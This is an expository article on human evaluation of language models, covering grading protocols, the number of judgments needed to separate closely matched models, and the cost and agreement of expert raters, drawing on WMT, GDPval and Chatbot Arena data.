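# Human evaluation of capable language models: cost, test-set design and keeping pace

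## How people grade language models

In a human evaluation of a language model, people read and grade the model's output. A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text, and current ones also produce spreadsheets, slides and working code. Companies use these grades to help choose which version to release, and public contest organisers use them to rank competing systems. Much of the evidence about human grading concerns translations, because machine translation has an unusually long record of it. The field's yearly contest, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT, from its early years as a workshop), has collected human grades since 2006.

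Many tests need no human grader because the answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters, which a program can compare with a key. Open-ended work has no such key. For example, the set of correct translations of a text is large and usually unknown (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021, *Experts, Errors, and Context*), so a good translation may be very different from the reference translation. Acceptable answers vary even more in office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations and had the results graded by professionals, who often weigh structure, style, format and relevance along with correctness.

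An automated grader is any program that grades output, such as a unit test that runs a piece of code, a proof checker, a metric trained on earlier human grades, or a second language model (a model grader). These programs are fast and cheap, but people still check their results. For example, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) ranked systems by automatic scores and stated that the more reliable human ranking would supersede its own.

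Many researchers skip human evaluation. Zouhar and Kocmi (2026), in *Pearmut*, reviewed 82 translation papers from 2025 conferences and found that 55 did not include it.

### One item, from source text to ranking

A human evaluation starts with a test set of items, which are prompts, tasks or source texts. Each model produces an output for each item. Raters grade the outputs according to a protocol, the rules for what they must mark or score. Each grade from a rater is called a judgment. A formula then combines the judgments into a result.

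In an example from *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), a system translated the English sentence "I've entered the burrata dimension." as "ich habe die Burrata-Dimension eingegeben". The verb *eingeben* means to enter something, such as a password, so the translation means that the speaker typed in the burrata dimension instead of stepping into it. The rater marked the wrong verb and its auxiliary, *habe*, and gave the sentence 70 out of 100.

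The experiment covered 13 translations of the same texts, twelve by machines and one by a person. Raters scored 207 segments from each translation. A segment is a passage that a rater scores as a unit, from a line to a long paragraph. The 70 was one of the 207 scores in the system's average. If the system had picked the right verb and scored 100, its average would have risen by about a seventh of a point.

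*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the same process at full scale. Automatic scores narrowed the field from 60 systems to roughly 18 per language pair, and people graded the remaining systems in 16 pairs. Each rating task took about an hour and mixed outputs from several systems, and every segment received two judgments. For English into Japanese, 40 raters made 7,182 judgments averaging 89 seconds each, or about 178 hours in total.

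A system's score was the plain average of its segment scores. The organisers tested the gaps between systems with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences between two systems' scores on the segments they share favour one system more than chance would explain. Systems that the test could not separate share a range of ranks. The system that led the automatic ranking in all but one language pair finished considerably lower in the human ranking. For the 2026 edition, WMT (2026) planned to drop the automatic cut and have people grade every submission that was not obviously broken.

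The choice of raters can change how systems rank, even when everything else stays the same. Freitag's team had both crowd workers and professional translators score the same Chinese-to-English translations on the same 0-to-6 scale. The crowd workers ranked one of the two human translations seventh out of ten, while the professionals ranked it second, behind the other human translation. Scores also depend on who grades which items. Zouhar and Kocmi note that if a program assigns items at random, a pessimistic rater may happen to see one model more often than the others, which lowers that model's score.

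### The main protocols

The oldest method is to ask raters for a number. In direct assessment, which was WMT's standard for some years, the rater gives each output an absolute score from 0 to 100. This is quick, and translators of any level can do it. But a sentence with a wrong verb might get a 70, and nobody could tell from the score that the verb was the problem. Raters also use the scale differently, so evaluators have to buy extra judgments to average out the noise.

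In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs for the same item and says which is better, instead of scoring them on a scale. The version with the wrong verb would lose to "Ich bin in die Burrata-Dimension eingetreten". A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. This method removes one source of noise, because a harsh rater is harsh on both outputs. But one output wins even when both are bad, and the win rate depends on which other models it is compared with. When there are many models, some may have faced only the strongest opponents, and evaluators have to correct for this, usually by fitting a statistical model. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers, does this. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) object that a ranking from a fitted model is harder to interpret than a simple average over items.

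In error marking, the rater points out what is wrong. The most detailed version in common use is Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. In the form that Freitag and colleagues gave it, a professional translator highlights each error, up to five per segment, and assigns it a category (accuracy, fluency, terminology, style or locale, with finer subdivisions) and a severity. The score is the sum of the points for each error. A major error adds 5 points, a minor one 1, and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A passage too garbled to pick out individual errors adds 25. Punctuation errors that change the meaning, such as leaving out the comma in "Let's eat, grandma", count as major. Freitag's team tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best combined a stable ranking with an ability to tell systems apart.

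Adding up penalties can count one mistake twice. In the burrata sentence, the system made a single mistake that affects two words, and if the rater marks both as major, the sentence loses 10 points instead of 5. Penalties also grow with length, so a text twice as long gets twice the penalty at the same quality. For these reasons, Kocmi and colleagues proposed error span annotation (ESA). Raters mark minor and major errors without naming categories, then give a score from 0 to 100 with their marks in view. WMT25 used ESA for all but two of its human-graded language pairs.

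Dropping the error categories seems to make little difference when the goal is to rank systems. Kocmi's team had one group redo part of an earlier WMT evaluation with MQM and other raters redo it with ESA, then compared both with the original MQM grades. Under each protocol, 74 of 78 pairs of systems came out in the same order as in the original. The typical ESA rater took 34 seconds per paragraph, compared with 49 for the typical MQM rater. MQM raters also need special training and earned twice as much per hour. The study covered only English to German, so the size of the saving may differ for other language pairs.

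Rubrics come from outside translation. A rubric is a written list of criteria for one item, often with points attached, and the rater checks the output against each criterion. For the burrata sentence, a criterion might be "renders *entered* as going in". In HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, physicians wrote the criteria, and, according to *Health-SCORE* (2026), a model grader only decides whether an answer meets them. Experts, who are scarce, are therefore needed only to write the list, which others can apply to any number of models. But a model loses no points for a fault that nobody foresaw, unless a general criterion happens to cover it.

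### Which is better, how good, and where it fails

People who commission an evaluation may want to know which of two models is better, how good a model is in absolute terms, or where it goes wrong. These questions call for different designs, so one set of grades may not answer all three.

To find the better of two models, evaluators need little more than the same raters scoring both models on the same items. The ranking can be right even when the scores are far too high or too low. In the ESA experiment, the original WMT crew marked 3.37 errors per segment, while the new crew, also using MQM on the same translations, marked 0.53. These counts differ by more than a factor of six, yet the two crews agreed on the order of 74 out of 78 pairs of systems.

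Judging how good a model is requires a scale that has meaning outside the contest, because even the top-ranked system can be poor. At WMT25, the best system for English into Bhojpuri averaged 94.5 out of 100, and the best for English into Maasai averaged 11.5. Scores from different languages and raters are not strictly comparable, but harsh rating could not plausibly have pulled usable translations down to 11.5. One remedy is to tie scores to the work a translation still needs, so that a publisher could act on them. Zouhar and colleagues tell their raters that 65 to 80 means a text needs light proofreading, 45 to 60 means it is usable only after substantial revision, and 20 or less means it must be translated again from scratch.

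To find out where a model fails, evaluators need test items that provoke failures and a record of those failures. ESA saves effort but provides less diagnostic detail, a tradeoff its inventors accept because they built it for evaluation. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the WMT26 human evaluation release contains 561,481 marked errors from 48 systems, all with the error type left blank. The release records where each error occurs, so someone could still sort the errors by type later, as a separate task.

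Pairwise comparisons can show why a model loses, as well as how often, if raters explain their choices. The GDPval graders wrote detailed reasons for their choices, which Patwardhan and colleagues sorted into groups. The 2025 versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok lost to human professionals most often because they had not followed the instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting.

### Grading by people and comparison with people

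Human grading, in which people judge a model's output, is easy to confuse with a human baseline, which is how well people perform on the same items as the model. An evaluation can have either without the other. For example, a multiple-choice exam marked by a program may come with the average score of human candidates, and raters may compare two chatbots on a task that no person has attempted.

For each task in GDPval, a professional and a model each produced a deliverable, and other professionals from the same occupation compared the two without being told which was which. They judged 47.6% of the deliverables from Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in that 2025 test, to be as good as the human's or better. That figure depends on which professionals did the tasks and which ones graded the results.

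Human baselines vary more than the phrase "human level" suggests. At WMT25, professional agencies supplied the human translations, and raters graded them blind alongside machine translations. The human translations ranked in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. They were alone in the top group for Icelandic, 20 points ahead of the best machine, but ranked in the fourth group for Serbian. Kocmi and colleagues note that a different sponsor paid for each language pair and that several agencies did the work, which may explain part of the variation.

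A human baseline means little unless the reader knows who the people were and how they worked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and what resources they had during the test. Reporting elsewhere is less thorough. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and found a human baseline in 49, only one of which stated a time limit.

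### Why better models are harder to grade

Grading was easier when models were bad. Weak systems differ a lot and make obvious errors, so a few hasty judgments will rank them. Freitag and colleagues warned in 2021 that as quality improves, the signal may be lost in raters' noise and bias. Recent results support this. When Zouhar and colleagues had raters score English-to-Japanese translations one at a time, the two best systems averaged 80.4 and 80.1, while two raters scoring the same translation differed by 20 points on average. With that much disagreement, it takes many judgments to detect a 0.3-point gap, if the gap is real at all. Old test sets make strong systems even harder to rank, since those systems get nearly everything on them right. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a new translation model, describes the widely used WMT24++ set as mostly "solved" by the top systems.

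Each judgment also costs more. The remaining errors are subtle and crowd workers tend to miss them, so evaluators need professionals. The tasks are also longer. A WMT rater judges a paragraph in a minute or two, whereas a GDPval task takes a professional seven hours on average to complete, and comparing two finished products took a grader over an hour. OpenAI's team collected nine comparisons per task for each model across 220 tasks. That is 1,980 comparisons per model, or around two thousand hours of skilled work if each comparison took a separate hour.

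## Why closely matched models need more judgments

Suppose that, over unlimited comparisons, raters would prefer model B to model A 55% of the time. The preference margin, δ, is the distance between this true win rate and one half, here 0.05. A win rate measured from a limited number of comparisons will be off by chance, and the smaller δ is, the more easily that error can hide or reverse the preference.

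The evaluator chooses a significance level and a target power before calculating how many comparisons are needed. At a significance level of 5%, 5% of studies of equal models will show a false difference. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference, and 90% is a common target.

Over n independent comparisons of closely matched models, the observed win rate has a standard error (its typical chance deviation) of about 0.5/√n. A result is significant at 5% if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from one half. To clear that threshold nine times out of ten, the true win rate must lie another 1.28 standard errors beyond it. So δ has to equal 3.24 standard errors:

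δ = 3.24 × 0.5/√n, and therefore n ≈ 2.63/δ².

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, recommends this formula for planning preference studies. It gives the following numbers.

| Preference margin δ | Win rate of the better model | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 70% | 66 |
| 0.10 | 60% | 263 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 1,052 |
| 0.02 | 52% | about 6,600 |
| 0.01 | 51% | about 26,000 |

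Halving the margin quadruples the work. Settling for 80% power saves only a quarter of it.

The leading models are now near the bottom of this table. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly report on the Chatbot Arena ranking, put the top two models at 1527 and 1520 points on 23 November. On Arena's scale, which comes from chess ratings, a 7-point lead means a win rate of about 51%, which takes some 26,000 direct comparisons to detect. In early September, IT之家 listed the leader at 1507 ± 5 points on 27,189 votes and the runner-up at 1505 ± 4 on 72,099. Those votes came from matchups against many opponents and did not settle which of the two models was better.

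Small studies also exaggerate the differences they find. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that 65% of people prefer. A study of 100 people has over 80% power to detect this preference, and a study of 25 has about 30%. With 25 people, at least 18 (72%) must prefer the same system for the result to be significant. So every study of that size that finds a significant preference for the better system overstates its lead. If researchers publish only their significant results, the literature will exaggerate improvements.

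Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons from 2019 conference papers in which people scored outputs on a rating scale. In 69% of the comparisons, raters saw 100 items or fewer, and each item usually received three ratings. Simulations based on several larger datasets showed that 100 items with three raters each would reliably detect only large differences, about a fifth of the scale, when scores vary as much as they did in most of those datasets.

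### Rare errors

An evaluator who counts errors faces the same problem. If two models fail on shares p₁ and p₂ of items, and each gets its own set of items, the number of items needed per model is

n ≈ 10.5 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 10.5 is the square of 3.24. Telling a 20% error rate from 30% takes about 390 items per model. Telling 2% from 3% takes about 5,100, and telling 0.2% from 0.3% about 52,000. In each case the better model makes a third fewer errors, so the relative improvement is the same.

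Errors provide the information needed to tell the two models apart, and strong models make few of them. When the error rates are 20% and 30%, the evaluator collects about 195 errors across both models. When the rates are 2% and 3%, the total is about 255, but the raters have to read 13 times as much output to find them.

Giving both models the same items reduces the number needed, because an unusually hard item lowers both scores and cancels out of the difference. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference was usually close to p(1 − p), where p is a model's accuracy. That is about half the variance from separate item sets, so the number of items needed to distinguish 2% from 3% falls to roughly 2,600. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, and human scores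 may behave differently.

Having each model answer every question several times also reduces noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a 198-question test, where going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can detect with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6, because the choice of questions also adds noise. The extra answers cost little when a program grades them, but when people do the grading, each one needs another judgment. Using that judgment on a new question instead would reduce the noise from both the answers and the choice of questions.

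### The margins in real comparisons

Lee estimated how often real comparisons are this close, using human votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors bring their own prompts, and MT-Bench, a fixed set of curated prompts. The analysis covered the 34 pairs of models from Arena with at least 200 decisive (non-tied) votes and 15 pairs from MT-Bench. The table shows the margins and how many decisive judgments each would need for 90% power.

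| | Chatbot Arena: margin | Judgments | MT-Bench: margin | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median pair | 0.321 | 26 | 0.285 | 32 |
| 25th percentile | 0.190 | 73 | 0.187 | 75 |
| 10th percentile | 0.082 | 395 | 0.047 | 1,175 |
| Median near-tie (margin of 0.10 or less) | 0.072 | 506 | 0.037 | 1,878 |

The top row suggests that human evaluation doesn't generally need huge samples. In the median Arena pair, the better model won 82% of decisive votes, and a few dozen judgments would have been enough to show that it was better. Only six of the 34 Arena pairs and three of the 15 MT-Bench pairs were near-ties.

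Lee attributes the large median to selection, arguing that pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes and so are more likely to reach the 200-vote cutoff. This is plausible, but Lee does not measure the size of the effect. In one check, the early margins of pairs with exactly 50 early votes each closely predicted their final margins (a rank correlation of 0.93). This shows that margins are stable, but it is little evidence about selection because these pairs had also gone on to reach 200 votes.

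A simpler reason to distrust the median is that developers usually compare a new model with its predecessor or closest rival. Few people need an evaluation to tell a strong model from a weak one. In the November ranking, the first model led the one in joint 18th place by only 37 points, which is a win rate of about 55%. Detecting a difference that small takes around 930 comparisons.

The figures for close pairs are rough because they are based on few pairs. When Lee resampled the pairs, the 10th percentile for Arena ranged from 0.057, which corresponds to about 800 judgments, to 0.186, which corresponds to 76. For MT-Bench, it ranged from 0.007 (more than 50,000 judgments) to 0.230 (50 judgments).

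Near-ties also occur outside chat. Lee found that they made up 14% of comparisons in a dataset of preferences between generated images and 41% of pairs of coding models, even though raters in the coding study could run the programs. Those shares include comparisons with as few as ten decisive votes. With ten votes, a six-to-four split counts as a near-tie even if the true margin is large, and two equal models can easily split seven to three.

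Lee also argues that curated prompts enlarge margins. For model pairs that appeared in both datasets, preferences varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena as on the curated MT-Bench prompts. But the margins in the table are, if anything, smaller on MT-Bench, so justifying curation requires other evidence about which items are informative.

Lee suggests planning the study with a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments. In the worked example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot comparisons, so δ is 0.06 and the full study needs about 731. But a win rate from 50 comparisons is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 70%. At 70%, the full study would need only 66 comparisons, though the models could also be too closely matched for any feasible study to separate them. A pilot this small can reveal little besides a very large difference.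 Card and colleagues instead recommend calculating power for a range of possible differences. An evaluator can then choose the smallest difference that would change a decision and budget for enough judgments to detect it.

### Spending a fixed budget

Lee proves a limit on how much more evaluators can get out of a fixed budget by concentrating on certain kinds of prompt.

If the prompts are divided into types, such as coding, letters and trivia, and δᵢ is the margin between the two models on type i, each judgment on that type adds information roughly proportional to δᵢ². The total over all judgments, K, measures how far the expected votes depart from coin tosses. For any statistical test, the chance of a false alarm and the chance of a miss add up to at least ½e^(−K) in the worst case. Making both errors unlikely therefore requires a large K, which takes more judgments when the margins are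 small.

When the margin is the same on every type, it makes no difference how the evaluator divides the judgments among types. Lee's theorem covers the harder case, where nobody knows where the difference lies. If evaluators give a type fewer judgments than its share of real use, the whole difference might lie in that type, and they would probably miss it. The safe plan is to sample each type in proportion to its share. No other plan, even one that adapts as votes come in, can beat this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. The theorem does not specify how large that factor is, so another plan might still need somewhat fewer judgments.

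The exception is a difference concentrated in a few types. Suppose there are ten equally common types, with a margin of 0.16 on one and none on the rest. Under a proportional plan, only a tenth of the judgments go to the one type where the models differ. In two-stage screening, the evaluator first collects a small, equal number of judgments on every type, then collects the rest only on the 10% to 30% of types with the largest apparent margins.

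In Lee's simulations, screening types in a first stage raised power when the difference was concentrated, but lowered it when the difference was spread out, because the screening used up judgments. By Lee's rule of thumb, screening takes about 30 judgments per type, so 20 types use about 600 before the second stage begins.

Lee then replayed the method on the real votes. On Arena it did not help on average and sometimes hurt. On MT-Bench it raised average power from 0.067 to 0.081. A test that cannot detect any real difference would still report one 5% of the time, so both plans were close to useless at those budgets, although one pair gained 17.5 percentage points. Screening also limits what the result shows, because a model that wins on the selected prompt types may not win on the mix of prompts that users send.

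The theorem covers two models and many prompts. With dozens of models, evaluators can also choose which model to grade next. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) studies policies that make this choice based on the results so far. Judgments can then go to closely matched models instead of those whose rank is already obvious, and Lee's result does not rule out needing far fewer judgments in this setting.

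### Ties and repeated judgments

These numbers include only decisive judgments. A tie costs as much to collect as a decisive judgment but does not favour either model. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three sets of arena votes in which 30% to 40% were ties. If 35% of judgments are ties, an evaluator needs about 1,600 judgments to get 1,052 decisive ones.

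The evidence is mixed on whether ties show that two models are equally good. Lee found more ties between close models, with a median tie rate of 21% for near-tie pairs and 11% for all well-sampled pairs. Tang and colleagues, with 106,000 votes between 55 models, found almost no link between ties and the gap in the two models' ratings. Ties were about 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. Lee measured closeness by head-to-head results and Tang and colleagues by overall rating, which may explain part of the conflict. Either way, many ties may mean only that the prompts were too easy, in which case more prompts of the same kind would produce more ties.

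The formulas also assume that judgments are independent, but multiple judgments of the same item are not. If a model misreads the instructions on a task, everyone who grades that output sees the same mistake. Adding raters makes it more certain that the output was bad, but it doesn't help estimate how often the model misreads instructions.

OpenAI's GDPval has nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. If all of them were independent, the smallest detectable margin would be 0.036. If the nine judgments of a task always agreed, they would count as one, and the smallest detectable margin with 220 independent comparisons would be 0.11. For correlations in between, the effective number of comparisons is 1,980/(1 + 8ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two judgments of the same task. A correlation of 0.3 gives about 580.

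Related items also make a test less precise. Miller looked at a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test was about as precise as one with a ninth as many unrelated questions. Translation test sets that take many segments from one document probably have this weakness too.

Arena mostly avoids correlation between votes on the same prompt, because nearly every vote there has its own prompt. When Lee allowed for this correlation, the standard errors did not change, but that check did not cover votes that share a rater. A rater who likes long answers will favour the wordier model across items, and pairing the outputs does not remove that bias. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that modelling how the same raters behave across items raises the budget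 needed for a significant result. On one toxicity dataset, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20.

### Whether such small differences matter

If it takes 26,000 comparisons to tell two models apart, then for many purposes nobody will notice which one they are using. When a small margin reflects a slight, general preference for one model's style, a buyer can reasonably pick the cheaper model.

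A win rate gives every loss the same weight. If two models are equally good except that one makes a dangerous error on 3% of items and the other on 2%, the safer model wins only 50.5% of comparisons, even if raters always reject the output with the error. Detecting that margin would take about 105,000 comparisons, compared with 5,100 items per model if raters count the dangerous errors directly. Over a million uses, the less safe model would make 10,000 more dangerous errors. A tiny margin may therefore mean that the evaluator is measuring the wrong thing.

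Some of a model's losses are serious failures. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to look again at GDPval tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a human professional. In about 29% of the ratings, the experts judged the model's work bad or catastrophic, and in about 3% they judged it catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice that would cause physical harm.

Errors can also be too rare to show up in a test. If a model fails once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 items has about a 10% chance of catching a failure, while a million uses would produce around a hundred. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that a model in use often receives orders of magnitude more queries than its evaluators tried. It proposes extrapolating from the measured probability of bad outputs instead of waiting to see one.

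Small gains can also accumulate within a long task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that gets each step right with probability p and fails the whole task at its first mistake. The model completes half of all tasks of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 138 at 99.5%. A gain of half a percentage point, which would take about 6,300 graded steps per model to detect, therefore doubles the length of the tasks the model can complete half the time. Some real models correct their mistakes, and Sinha and colleagues found that others make more errors once their context contains earlier ones. The formula leaves out both behaviours, so it illustrates the effect but should not be used as a forecast.

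Gains also accumulate across releases. If each of ten successive versions beats the last with a 51% win rate, and preferences combine as the Arena scale assumes, the final version beats the starting model about 60% of the time. Confirming any one of those steps takes 26,000 comparisons, while confirming the total gain takes about 270. A developer who rejects every improvement too small to detect could reject all ten.

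### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

Suppose model B wins 104 of 200 comparisons with model A, or 52%. The difference is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the models are equivalent. The 95% confidence interval for B's true win rate runs from about 45% to 59%, which includes equality, a clear lead for B and a modest lead for A.

To claim that two models are equal, an evaluator has to declare in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the true difference is smaller. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the limit and the other to rule out one below it. Showing that two truly equal models are within 0.05 of an even win rate takes about 1,080 comparisons at 90% power, slightly more than it takes to detect a difference of that size.

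The result depends heavily on the limit. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on the 100-point ESA scale, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, allows 10 percentage points. Four of its models did significantly better in one language than in the other, but their scores in the two languages still counted as equivalent because the gaps were at most 4.8 points. With a limit of 3 points, some might not have counted as equivalent.

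In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model (one stored with less precision to save memory) performed as well as the original. None had stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent. In Singh's experiment, two compressed versions of one model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems. Singh calculates that certifying them as equal to within 2 points would take 2,730 problems for 80% power. That figure accounts for the chance of failing only one of the two required tests. Accounting for both raises it to about 3,800.

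Two models can behave differently even when there is good evidence that their scores are equal. Singh's two versions disagreed on nearly 18% of the problems, but each had nearly the same number of wins. In a larger collection of published results, the original and compressed models had exactly the same score in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

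## What an expert judgment costs and how reliable it is

The number of judgments is only one part of what an evaluation costs. The total is roughly

cost = judgments × hours per judgment × hourly wage + recruiting raters + writing items.

Better models raise every part of the cost. Closely matched models need more judgments, and each judgment takes longer. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on handing research tasks to AI, argues that checking time grows with a document's length and the depth of its reasoning, since a checker who skips a step can miss errors that compound. Wages rise because fewer people can do the checking. Anyone who reads German can spot a garbled German sentence, but it may take a tax lawyer to notice that a polished memo relies on a repealed rule. Experts like this are also harder to recruit, and evaluators need them to write test items that strong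 models can't already handle.

The first three terms multiply, so if all three double, grading costs eight times as much. Recruiting and item writing are closer to one-off costs, which evaluators can spread over every model they test on the same items.

### What GDPval took to build and grade

OpenAI's GDPval shows how large these costs can get. It has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations, and OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues required experts to have at least four years of experience in their occupation and to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Fewer than one in ten applicants got to write tasks. Each task consists of a request and a finished deliverable. At least three people reviewed each task, and the average was five, which makes about 6,600 reviews in total. The average task represents $391 of work at median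 US wages, and the full set about $517,000.

The paper's main text reports that the average task takes an expert seven hours, but the appendix gives averages of 8.6 hours for the full set and 9.5 for the open set. Very long tasks raise these averages. Half the tasks in the open set take five hours or less, and the longest takes 100 hours.

Grading is slow partly because experts must read the request and its reference files before ranking the deliverables. A grader's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes on average, which is worth $86 at the median wage of about $47 an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues note that this wage is probably below the market rate for such experienced people.

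Suppose an evaluator compares two models directly, once on each of the open set's 220 tasks. Those 220 independent comparisons would reliably detect only a win rate of about 61% or more. Detecting a 55% win rate (δ = 0.05) takes 1,052 comparisons, which is over 1,000 expert hours at an hour each, or about 1,900 at 109 minutes each. It also requires 1,052 different tasks, because repeated judgments of one task are not independent, and the open set has only about a fifth of that number.

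### What expert raters earn

A few companies now recruit professionals to train and grade AI models. Mercor, one of the largest, claimed on its website in January 2026 that its average rate was $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026). Its listings ranged from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts.

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* covers 3,988 roles listed with an hourly rate on 4 December 2026. The job board calculates each platform's median advertised rate in a field, and the table shows the highest and lowest of these medians.

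| Field | Highest-paying platform | Lowest-paying platform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 |
| Law | $141 | $20 |
| Software and IT | $110 | $30 |

AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $60 an hour for evaluating code. *Metric Match* (2026) puts expert oncologists at up to $500 an hour, with some tasks taking several hours. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) puts the top of the market at $1,000 an hour. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* (2026) estimates an average of $31 an hour for AI trainers of all kinds.

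These are mostly advertised rates, and they cover training work as well as grading. An evaluator who hires through a platform also pays the platform's margin. Rates differ as much between platforms as between fields, partly because platforms hire in different countries. But location can't explain all of the difference, because among law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, one platform's median was $300 and another's was $24.

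The price of a single judgment varies even more than the hourly rate. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three undergraduates each marked short answers for about six hours and received a $75 gift card. Together they produced 10,800 labels, at about six seconds and two cents per label. *RAVEL* (2026) paid writing experts $10 to score nine pieces, or about $1.11 per score. A GDPval comparison at $86 costs about 4,000 times as much as one of the students' labels.

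The next table shows the cost of 109-minute comparisons at three wages: the $47 used in GDPval's estimate, Mercor's average of $86, and the $300 median at the best-paying platform for lawyers, doctors and finance experts.

| Win rate to detect | Comparisons | Hours | At $47 an hour | At $86 an hour | At $300 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 220 | 400 | $19,000 | $34,000 | $120,000 |
| 55% | 1,052 | 1,900 | $90,000 | $164,000 | $573,000 |
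| 52% | about 6,600 | 12,000 | $565,000 | $1.0 million | $3.6 million |
| 51% | about 26,000 | 48,000 | $2.3 million | $4.1 million | $14 million |

Recruiting experts and writing test items add to the cost of expert judgments. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), for example, paid 38 experts a total of $48,700 to annotate and clean its test data.

### How often experts agree

Two GDPval experts who graded the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues measure agreement by scoring a preference for the model as 1, a preference for the human as 0 and a tie as 0.5, then subtracting the difference between the two experts' scores from 1. If both experts flipped coins, they would agree 50% of the time, so 71% is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Other experts who reviewed GPT-5's losses also disagreed with some of the original grades, preferring the model's work in 23%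 of their ratings.

Agreement was highest for the weakest models because, according to Patwardhan and colleagues, weak outputs are easier to tell from human work and less likely to win. Part of the effect follows from the win rates alone. GPT-4o beat the human professional in only 12.5% of comparisons, and two graders who voted at random in those proportions would agree 78% of the time, ignoring ties. At GPT-5's win rate of 39%, they would agree only 52% of the time. Lower agreement on strong models therefore doesn't show that the graders became less careful, though it leaves the evaluator with more split votes.

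Disagreement also raises the number of judgments needed. Suppose one deliverable in each pair really is better, and each expert picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

A = q² + (1 − q)².

At A = 0.71, q is 0.82, so an expert picks the better deliverable about four times in five. If model B does better work on a fraction ½ + δ of tasks, experts will prefer it in a fraction ½ + (2q − 1)δ of comparisons. Their mistakes shrink the margin, so detecting it takes 1/(2q − 1)², or 1/(2A − 1), times as many comparisons.

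At 71% agreement, judging errors multiply the number of comparisons needed by 2.4. A model that does better work on 55% of tasks would win only about 53% of comparisons, and detecting its lead would take about 2,500 comparisons instead of 1,052. At 60% agreement, the multiplier is 5. This calculation is crude, because experts probably make more mistakes on close pairs than on lopsided ones, and in some pairs neither deliverable is better.

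Studies of ratings usually report agreement as a coefficient, such as Krippendorff's α or Cohen's κ, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. These coefficients tend to fall when all the outputs are good, because they measure raters' noise relative to the differences between outputs. For numerical scores, reliability is roughly the variance in quality divided by the combined variance of quality and noise. If the standard deviation is 20 points for quality and 10 for noise, reliability is 400/500, or 0.8. If better models reduce the standard deviation of quality to 10 points, reliability drops to 0.5 with the same raters.

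### Why raters disagree about good answers

Some disagreement is a matter of taste. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored Korean essays by students and by four language models. All three gave every model an average 9 to 31 points higher than the students'. But two readers ranked Qwen2 first and the third ranked GPT-4o first, and they disagreed about whether Solar was better than Llama 3.1. They agreed more on total scores than on creativity or natural phrasing. Three readers were enough to establish the large gap between models and students, but the order of the models depended on the reader.

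Hiring more raters gives a more precise estimate of how many people prefer each output, but it can't settle which preference is right. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) asked people to compare scientific passages with versions that a language model had improved. The raters tended to find the improved versions clearer and more exciting. On trustworthiness and authenticity, some clearly favoured the human text and others strongly preferred the model's. Averaging two such groups can suggest indifference even if few raters are indifferent.

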